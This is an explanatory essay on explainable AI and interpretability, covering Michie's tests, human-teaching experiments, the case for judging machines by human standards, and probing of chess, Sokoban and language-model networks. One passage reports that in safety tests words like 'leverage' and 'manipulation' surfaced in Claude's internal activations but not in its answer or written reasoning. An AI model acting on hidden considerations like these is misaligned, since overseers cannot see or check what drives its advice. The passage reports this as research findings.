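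Good strategies aren't a random sample of possible strategies. In a game such as chess, anyone who can write down the rules can also write "work backwards from every checkmate and choose the quickest win". The seven-piece endgame tablebases take up 18.4 terabytes even in a compact format, but a short program can generate them. Theorists call the length of the shortest program that produces something its Kolmogorov complexity, and by this measure the tablebases are simple.

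A short description is of little use to a player who can't do the calculation it requires. People need a description they can both remember and apply quickly, and a good strategy may not have one. Sometimes they can get one by accepting worse results, as people do when they solve a Rubik's cube. Researchers can measure a simplified rule's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the original. But small departures from the original can make the results much worse. In one six-piece chess position, White can force checkmate in 72 moves with the right first move, but every other first move leads to a draw.

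Decisions such as Willa's, about her children's quarrel over money, don't have even a short but impractical description. Nobody has written down what counts as success, so there is no defined outcome to work backwards from.

### Michie's test: can the machine teach it?

Computer scientists met this problem early, when they trained programs to judge how far chess endings were from a win. The programs produced decision trees (branching series of questions about the position) so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

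In 1988 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as explicit rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches the result to people, who then do better than people who studied only the data. *Learning to Play* places AlphaGo, along with most modern machine learning, in the weak category.

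The comparison with studying the data is important because people learn from examples anyway. If they improve after reading an explanation, they might have improved just as much without it. Experimenters therefore compare two groups and calculate

*E* = *C*<sub>ex</sub> − *C*<sub>h</sub>,

where *C*<sub>h</sub> is the average accuracy on new cases of people who briefly studied examples, and *C*<sub>ex</sub> is the accuracy of people who also received the machine's explanation. A positive *E* means that the explanation helped, and a negative one means that it did harm.

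*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites accuracy after brief study as an answer to the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition. The score always belongs to a particular group of people, which fits a point in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), that different scientists may need different explanations. It measures whether people can carry a strategy out. They could score well without being able to justify the strategy or recognize where it breaks down. (Researchers use a related test, teachability, to select concepts from inside a network that people can learn.)

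*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the first test of Michie's highest standard. The study used inductive logic programming, in which a system learns logical rules from examples. In a small program of this kind, *p* holds between X and Y if *p1* holds between X and some Z and also between Z and Y, and *p1* holds if the first person is the father or mother of the second. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then *p* holds between John and Harry, because *p* means "grandparent". In a first experiment, how well people understood a program depended on how complex it was and on whether it contained anonymous names like *p1*.

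In the second experiment, people failed to work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply the definition the system had learned. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once someone explains them. If most of a machine's discoveries were of this kind, teaching them to people would be fairly easy.

### When an explanation makes people worse

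Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested the same idea on a game strategy, using a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game. Players take turns occupying nine territories and win by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. They needed the disguise because earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. Adults already knew the game too well, and school pupils found the explanations overwhelming.

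Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then chose moves in 15 others. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

In this game, a pair is two of a player's pieces in a winning line whose third place is empty. The program's rule for winning in two moves is to create two pairs with one move and leave the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one of them. To win in three, the player first makes a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and chooses it so that they can win in two after the block.

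The explanations helped with two-move wins (*p* = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 3% of experiments). They made no difference to one-move wins. On three-move wins, the group that received explanations started level with the other group but did worse afterwards (*p* = 0.005). A strict correction for making three comparisons would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.017. Only the three-move result meets that threshold, so the evidence that explanations can harm is stronger than the evidence that they helped.

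Ai and colleagues account for this with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation can't help unless applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly, and players can see a one-move win without any rule. The rule must also be small enough to learn. They picture the learner as searching through possible rules, whose number is

*m*<sup>*n*</sup> *p*<sup>(1+*j*)*n*</sup>

for a rule of *n* clauses, where *m* is the number of templates for a clause, *p* is the number of basic concepts and *j* is the maximum number of conditions in a clause. In this game *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. Four clauses allow about a million rules, and seven allow about 34 billion.

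Written answers suggested that the online participants could manage about two clauses and a small group of university students about four. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses, so people probably learned part of it and applied that part wrongly. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers derived the limits from the same experiment they were trying to explain, so they would have to confirm them with another game.

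The written answers also show people carrying out a strategy without being able to give reasons for it. Participants had to describe the thinking behind some of their moves. None of the 86 descriptions of three-move wins met the standard for a good description, yet 49 of the moves were correct. Some of those correct moves were probably lucky guesses.

Teaching a strategy in smaller pieces may avoid the harm. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes an experiment with merge sort, a method that sorts a list by combining shorter lists that are already sorted. For example, the lists 4, 6 and 2, 5 become 2, 4, 5, 6. Participants weighed pictures of fruit on a virtual balance and arranged them by weight. Some learned to merge before they learned to sort, others learned to sort first, and half of each group saw explanations of merging. According to *Ultra Strong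 Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), explanations in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort.

In these experiments, researchers had to write the explanations, or templates for the explanations, by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues had language models write them instead. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, and the strategy was to choose tests that divide the possible faults evenly. With eight equally likely faults, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, while one that separates one from seven yields only 0.54 bits. Participants trained on circuits, and the researchers then tested them on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists.

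Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem, even though language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier experiments. Among the 56 people who started well, the expert explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with examples alone. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be tested in another experiment. The machine-written explanations came from models of early 2025, and newer models may write better ones. Researchers will still have to test explanations on people, because the judges' ratings did not predict whether people would learn from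 them.

### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Many experts would fail Michie's test as well. A doctor with a reliable hunch may be unable to teach it to anyone, and her patients may follow it all the same. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Johnson and colleagues also remark that people face their own version of AI's explainability problem. The argument against this double standard goes as follows:

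1. People often can't tell what produced their own judgements.
2. We accept those judgements anyway when the person is competent.
3. We should hold machines and people to the same standard unless they differ in some way that matters.
4. They don't differ in such a way.
5. So we shouldn't demand more explanation from a competent machine than from a competent person.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence for the first premise. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by guessing what would plausibly cause such a choice.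 The guess is accurate when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

This evidence is about what caused a judgement, and a person can be wrong about the cause while still giving a good reason. A surgeon may misremember what first made her uneasy about an operation but point to a shadow on the scan that justifies a delay, which her colleagues can check. For a language model too, whether a stated reason is good is separate from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. The evidence therefore supports the first premise well for causes but much less for reasons.

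*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends something close to the second premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. London argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, producing good results and verifying them can matter more than explaining them. He would limit each AI system to tasks on which its accuracy has been tested. This argument supports careful testing well, but it gives less support to trusting unexplained judgement in general, since trials can test a drug on thousands of patients and doctors have to pass examinations before anyone relies on their hunches.

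Critics of the argument mostly dispute the fourth premise. One difference is that people share background knowledge, which a program may lack without anyone noticing. Daphne can't explain every hunch, but her patient can assume that she won't recommend months of pain in exchange for an extra week of life, because she knows without being told that he would hate it. Defenders can reply that people with a common background also have common blind spots. Top poker players had all learned to dismiss huge overbets, so they couldn't easily correct one another.

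People can also answer for their decisions. A patient can question Daphne, ask her to reconsider, or complain to the body that licenses her. A hospital could take responsibility for its program instead, as a manufacturer does for a drug whose workings are obscure. That would provide for compensation after something has gone wrong, but it does less for a patient who wants to contest the recommendation beforehand, because a good overall record gives him nothing specific to dispute.

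Machine errors are less familiar than human ones. Hospitals have had generations to learn how tired or overconfident doctors go wrong, and they use second opinions and checklists to catch the mistakes. The Go program KataGo was stronger than any human for years before anyone exploited its weakness against rings of stones. If a hundred hospitals use the same program, they may also all make the same mistake, whereas a hundred doctors will make partly different ones. But testers can give a program the same case a thousand times, or change only the patient's age and see whether the advice changes, which they can't do with a doctor. The unfamiliar errors are a reason to test programs systematically, and such testing doesn't require the program to explain itself.

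These objections defeat the fourth premise as a general claim, but they don't show that a machine must reveal its inner workings before anyone may use it. Zerilli and colleagues don't ask for that. They want the kind of explanations people give one another, in terms of aims and reasons. For a move from a tablebase, the only such explanation may be that it leads to the fastest win. That is enough for a player who just wants to win, because a second program can check every entry in the table against the positions one move away. Willa would need more from a program that advised her about her children, because no one can check that advice against a table and she would have to judge it largely by the reasons behind it.

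## Finding plans inside a neural network

A neural network is easier to examine than Daphne's brain. Researchers can run the network on the same case as often as they like, record every activation, and change some activations to see how that affects the decision. But the activations are thousands or millions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers mostly use two tools, the linear probe and the intervention, to find out what the numbers represent and which of them affect the decision.

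### Present or used?

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Researchers choose a fact, such as whether White can capture the black queen, and collect many chess positions for which they know the answer. They run the network on each position and record the activations **z** at one layer. They then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score

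**w**·**z** + *b*

is high when White can take the queen and low otherwise. Finally, they try the formula on new positions. If it predicts well, that layer contains information about the queen in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

In an intervention, researchers overwrite or add to some of a network's activations while it is running, then compare its decision with the one it makes without the intervention. If the decision differs, and similar changes elsewhere have much less effect, the network was using those activations.

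Suppose a tiny hospital program stores a patient's age and blood pressure unchanged as two activations, *h*₁ = 70 and *h*₂ = 150, and recommends a drug whenever *h*₂ is above 140. A probe can predict the patient's age perfectly from *h*₁, but researchers can set *h*₁ to 20 or 90 without changing the recommendation. If they lower *h*₂ to 130 instead, the program no longer recommends the drug. These tests show that the program uses blood pressure and ignores age, which a probe couldn't have revealed because it would predict either value equally well.

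Probes and interventions can both mislead. A complicated enough probe could compute the answer itself rather than read it from the network, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. An intervention can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the network may then make errors unrelated to the fact being studied. If an intervention has no effect, the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

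### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so there was no obvious reason to expect it to represent the game as people do. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network.

The researchers treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and piece mobility. The researchers wrote another 116, including ones for forks and pins. For each numerical concept, they trained probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

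Each layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe could easily pick up coincidences. To prevent this, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimized

(1/*N*) Σ (**w**·**z**<sub>*n*</sub> + *b* − *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)² + *λ*(‖**w**‖₁ + |*b*|),

where *c*<sub>*n*</sub> is the value of the concept in position *n*. The first part is the average squared error. The second penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. They scored the probes by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

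After about 64,000 training steps, probes could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, and they became more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead by itself, before the tree search begins. Other concepts, such as the balance of material, were easiest to predict in an early layer and harder in later ones. The network may use them in an intermediate calculation and then discard them, so researchers who examined only the last layer would miss them.

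In 12 of the positions where the probe's errors were largest, it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish's formula did. White could take the black queen in all 12. The formula can leave out a capture like this because Stockfish's search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account.

These results show that the information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure only correlation. A probe for king safety might even have detected some other quantity that usually rises and falls with king safety.

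Probes also find only what somebody has thought to look for. If part of AlphaZero's strength comes from an idea that no human player has had, nobody can label positions to train a probe for it. A long list of familiar concepts found by probes can therefore make a network look more human than it is. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for ideas in AlphaZero that no human player has had.

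### Pushing boxes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of how its moves would change the board. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this type solve more puzzles when they get extra time before moving. This looks like planning, but it might come from a large stock of rules of thumb.

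Bush and colleagues first trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. The probes used only the square's 32 activations at one layer, yet they did far better than probes given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

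They then watched the routes develop. Some grew forward from a box and others grew backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In some puzzles, a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows more accurately predicted what the player later did.

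For the intervention, the group built 400 levels, each with a short solution and a longer one. In half of them the player could take either of two paths, and in the other half a box could. The network normally chooses the short route. Each probe has a vector of weights **w**<sub>*k*</sub> for each answer *k*, and the researchers added these vectors directly to the activations **g** of particular squares:

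**g**′ = **g** + **w**<sub>*k*</sub>.

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Player takes the long path: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box takes the long path: probe vectors | Random vectors |
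|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, so a high success rate alone would have been weak evidence. The large differences in most comparisons are good evidence that the network acts on the routes the probes found. The routes also changed after the interventions, as expected if the network had formed a new plan.

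A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a decision, would have given a vaguer answer. If the map highlights a box near the player, viewers may disagree about whether the network is about to push the box, is avoiding it, or will come back for it later, because the map is consistent with all three. Bush and colleagues decided against saliency maps because they can depend on subjective interpretation, and cite a 2020 paper by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, *Exploratory not explanatory*. An arrow from a probe is easier to test, because people can check whether the box moves in that direction.

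McGrath and colleagues mention a study in which saliency maps from a trained network and an untrained one looked the same, which is another reason for caution. They also describe an experiment in which chess players solved puzzles using saliency maps, and the type of map affected their speed and accuracy. A map may therefore help someone find a good move without showing how the program found it.

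The Sokoban network has only three layers, and its activations are laid out like the board, so it was unusually easy to guess where a plan might be. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

### Looking ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a better test because its developers built it to win at chess, not for research. It is modelled on AlphaZero and is the strongest chess program based on a neural network. The version researchers have studied has 15 layers and about 109 million weights. Even without tree search, it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

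In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela's network looks ahead internally when it runs without search. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

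The group tested this by activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the winning move.
2. Alter the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network's preference changes.
3. Run the network on the altered position and save its activations.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer substitute the saved activations.
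5. Measure how far the probability of the winning move falls.

In step 2, they chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela and a small effect on a weaker version of it. This ruled out crude differences, such as a missing queen, which would have affected both. They also used only puzzles that Leela could solve and the weaker version couldn't, which left about 22,500 of the original 900,000.

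They measured the fall in log odds, where the log odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced them by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

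Jenner and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. An attention head is a component that passes information between squares, and one head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control such connections. When the researchers set the one for this connection to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict with 92% accuracy where the third move would land, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of Leela.

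Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar but weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves. He also studied 609 puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disrupting the activations for a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which suggests it compares alternatives.

Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Probes can find information about the opponent's replies in Leela, but patching the squares of those replies gave Cruz no conclusive evidence that Leela uses it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles to make a difference. Patching can also miss information that the network spreads over several places.

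Together, these experiments are strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in difficult tactical positions. They provide little evidence about quiet positions, where general principles might be enough. Cruz says he can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For someone who wants to understand a particular move, this distinction may matter less than knowing which future moves the choice depended on.

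### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that Leela often finds a winning plan but doesn't follow it. They used a technique known as the logit lens, switching off all the layers after a given point and having the network choose a move from the activations it had so far. The choices generally improve as more layers are kept. In a tournament between these versions of the network, the one that stopped after the first layer had a rating of 609 and the full network had 2268.

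In some puzzles, however, a middle layer chose the winning move and the full network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", and 23,601 puzzles that met the same difficulty criteria but that Leela solved. The winning line in a forgotten puzzle usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

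Leela had looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles too. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on them, future moves still affected the probability of the winning move, though somewhat less than in the solved puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. Anyone who used the plan found inside the network to predict Leela's move would have been wrong.

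The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but sometimes overrides a winning sacrifice. To test this, they added a vector to Leela's activations that made it put less weight on limiting the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

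This is good evidence that caution contributes to the problem, especially since random vectors helped much less. But with the change, Leela also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than stop Leela from discarding answers it had already found. It may have made Leela bolder in general, which would help because, as Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge, puzzles favour sacrifices. They also say they haven't worked out exactly how the network implements its caution.

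Leela normally combines its network with a tree search. When the researchers ran the search used to produce Leela's training data, it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. As with AlphaGo, describing only the network would therefore give a poor account of the whole program.

The finding helps people decide when to trust the network without its search, because it shows that the network's choice is worth checking in positions that call for a sacrifice. People learned about KataGo's trouble with rings of stones only after an adversary had exploited it, but looking inside a network may sometimes reveal a weakness before an opponent finds it.

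### The unspoken words of a language model

Researchers can use the chessboard to work out where to look for a plan in a chess network, but a language model has no board. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a way to use the model's vocabulary instead. The researchers studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are commercial systems and far less specialized than Leela.

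Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. For each layer *ℓ*, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations **h**<sub>*ℓ*</sub> would affect the activations at the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂**h**<sub>final</sub>/∂**h**<sub>*ℓ*</sub>.

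Multiplying **h**<sub>*ℓ*</sub> by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> and applying the model's usual output stage gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens skips the multiplication, so it works less well in early layers, where the model represents information differently.

In one test, the researchers told Claude to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens's highest-scoring words included "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", the intermediate step, and then "seven", the answer. Claude's output contained only the sentence about the painting.

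The researchers also changed Claude's answers by editing its activations. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the activations' component along the "soccer" direction with an equal one along the "rugby" direction, Claude answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

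This isn't very surprising, since the lens selects directions that affect what the model says. In a more revealing experiment, the researchers recorded Claude's activations when it was about to discuss a concept, and split them into a part they could build from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part made up 6–7% of the variation in the activations. Swapping it put the new word among the top five answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the remainder did so in 5%. A small part of the model's activity seems to determine most of what it can report.

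The researchers call this part a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness. (According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory.) The researchers report that Claude can still write fluently without the workspace but has trouble with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" sometimes appeared in the workspace when the model's answer didn't mention them. Someone checking an AI's advice would want to see any considerations it left unstated, which may also be missing from the reasoning the model writes out.

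But a consideration can affect an answer without appearing in the lens. The researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Claude supplied one, but "adjective" appeared among the top words in the lens only when they asked which part of speech came next. So if a hospital used the lens on a language model and never saw the word "cost", it couldn't rule out that cost had influenced the advice. The basic version of the lens also covers only ideas that correspond to a single token. Probes have a similar limitation, since they can detect only the concepts researchers have chosen.

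### Why is the plan a good one?

Probes and interventions can show which futures a network takes into account, such as the rook's arrival on h4 or a box's route around a wall. They can also show which features of a situation matter to it. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from a handful of human concepts. They found that early in training the estimate depended mainly on material, and that king safety and mobility became important only later. People could use these results to describe roughly what AlphaZero had learned to weigh in a position.

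None of this explains why the choice is good. The plan to put a rook on h4 makes sense to us because we know that checkmate wins the game, and we didn't learn that from the probe. If the plan led instead to a quiet position that AlphaZero rated highly, we might learn that the rating depended on mobility but still not know whether mobility deserved so much weight there. To find out, someone would have to play the position out many times or find an argument that a chess player could follow.

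Willa can't play it out. Suppose a language model advises her to divide her money equally between her children, and researchers find "fairness" in its activations. When they replace it with "peace", the model instead advises her to give more to the child who is threatening to break off contact. Willa would have learned what the advice depended on, but she would still have to decide whether fairness mattered more than peace in her family.

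## Finding and teaching concepts that people lack

Probes can't find an idea that no player has had, because nobody can label positions for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe a way to find such ideas without labels. They also describe a small trial in which they tried to teach some of these ideas to four of the world's best chess players. They published a first version of the paper in 2023 as *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

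Schut and colleagues write *H* for human knowledge of a subject and *M* for a machine's knowledge of it. Some knowledge belongs to both. McGrath and colleagues, for example, could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. Some belongs only to people, as when Go players see that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger. The rest of *M*, written *M* − *H*, is machine-unique knowledge, which a system uses and people don't yet have. Schut and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example. Go players have since accepted the idea, so it now belongs to both sets.

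A machine can also beat people by calculating further, even if it has no knowledge that they lack. Schut and colleagues look instead for knowledge that people lack and for new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people have. The difference matters for teaching because a grandmaster can learn a new idea but will never examine 80 thousand positions a second.

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because players have long recorded their ideas, which gives researchers a fairly clear picture of *H*, and because ratings measure how well both people and programs play.

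### From a choice of moves to a vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Someone who has learned what a beak is, for instance, can find the beak on an unfamiliar bird. They represent a concept in AlphaZero as a vector, a direction in the activations of one layer. Earlier work on many kinds of network supports the assumption that concepts are stored this way, but the method would miss any concept that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form.

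The researchers started with positions that were likely to involve advanced ideas. To find them, they took two versions of AlphaZero whose ratings differed by 75 points, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves. An idea that explains such a disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late in its training.

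For each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred line of play, consisting of its own move, the expected reply, its next move and so on. It also produces many lines that it rates lower. The researchers recorded the network's activations at every step of both, **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> for the preferred line and **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for an inferior one. They then looked for the vector **v** that solves this problem:

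minimize ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**·**z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ **v**·**z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t*.

As with the probes for human concepts, keeping ‖**v**‖₁ small pushes most of the weights to zero. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the inferior one at every step. (A vector of zeros would satisfy this trivially, so a useful solution has to separate the lines by some margin.)

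Suppose a layer had only three activations. After the first move, they are 3, 1 and 5 in the preferred line and 1, 2 and 4 in the inferior one. After the second move, they are 4, 4 and 2 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 6 in the inferior one. Only the first activation is higher in the preferred line after both moves. If the preferred line has to score at least one point more at each step, the solution is **v** = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the other two activations zero weight.

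AlphaZero may choose a line because it increases something, such as piece activity, or avoids something, such as losing a piece. In the second case, the researchers reverse the inequality. They leave out pairs of lines that scored about equally in the search, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The researchers used two layers. Each has so many activations that many vectors could separate a single pair of lines by chance. To make this less likely, they added inferior lines that branch off from the preferred line after one move, two moves and so on. Each extra line adds conditions that the vector has to meet.

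The researchers chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. For each layer, they counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In one layer, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the other, they found 6,771 and 6,544. The counts for the raw board descriptions were nearly equal (728 and 730). AlphaZero's games therefore produce patterns of activation that human games don't, although an extra direction might just as easily come from an odd kind of position as from a good idea.

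A vector that meets all the conditions may still mix several ideas. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) tested concept vectors on artificial images of coloured shapes. When red and triangles often occurred together, their vectors became entangled, and red then appeared to matter more to how the network recognized striped triangles. Two chess ideas that usually occur together could merge in the same way.

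### Filtering by teachability and novelty

Most of the vectors that come out of this process are no use for teaching. Some represent ideas that people already have, and others apply only to the position they came from. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept:

1. Find more positions in which the vector scores the preferred line above an inferior one. They call these positions prototypes.
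2. Choose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero whose network agrees with the final network's choice of move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes, so that the probabilities it gives to moves come closer to the final network's.
4. Test the student on the remaining prototypes.

The student can already play chess but doesn't know the concept. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. Keeping only the concepts that students could learn from prototypes removed 97.6% of the concepts.

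The comparison with random positions doesn't completely isolate the concept, because student networks trained on prototypes also did better than those trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes may therefore teach chess in general as well as the one concept. The results also don't show that people can learn whatever the student can, because the student is the same kind of network as its teacher.

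The researchers then tested whether AlphaZero's games described each remaining concept better than human games did. For each set of games, they found directions that together account for the variation in the activations, **u**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>h</sup> for the human games and **u**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>a</sup> for AlphaZero's. They combined *k* of these directions to get as close to **v** as possible, and compared the errors that remained:

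novelty = min<sub>*β*</sub> ‖**v** − Σ *β*<sub>*i*</sub>**u**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>h</sup>‖² − min<sub>*γ*</sub> ‖**v** − Σ *γ*<sub>*i*</sub>**u**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>a</sup>‖².

If ten directions from human games leave an error of 0.6 and ten from AlphaZero's games leave an error of 0.5, the novelty score is 0.1. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

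### A pawn one square further forward

The concepts that survive have no names. People can only look at the prototypes and try to work out what they have in common.

In one prototype, White has a bishop to bring into play. A grandmaster in the trial moved it straight to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it further, to g5. Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. White loses no time, because each side has made one extra move. The position is the same as the grandmaster's, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

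Black's king then moves to that side of the board, where the advanced pawn leaves it less secure. In one continuation that AlphaZero calculated, a black knight moves and opens a bishop's attack on White's queen. White captures the knight instead of moving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points and a knight and bishop together are worth 6, so White seems to have made a bad trade. When players sacrifice a queen, it is usually for an immediate gain, such as checkmate. Here White keeps bringing out pieces and relies on the long-term weakness of Black's king. White is better with the black pawn on h6 but would be losing if it were still on h7.

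In another prototype of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare for sacrificing a pawn in front of White's own king several moves later. The grandmaster missed this idea too and, after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, called the queen move useful but the plan to push the pawn "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

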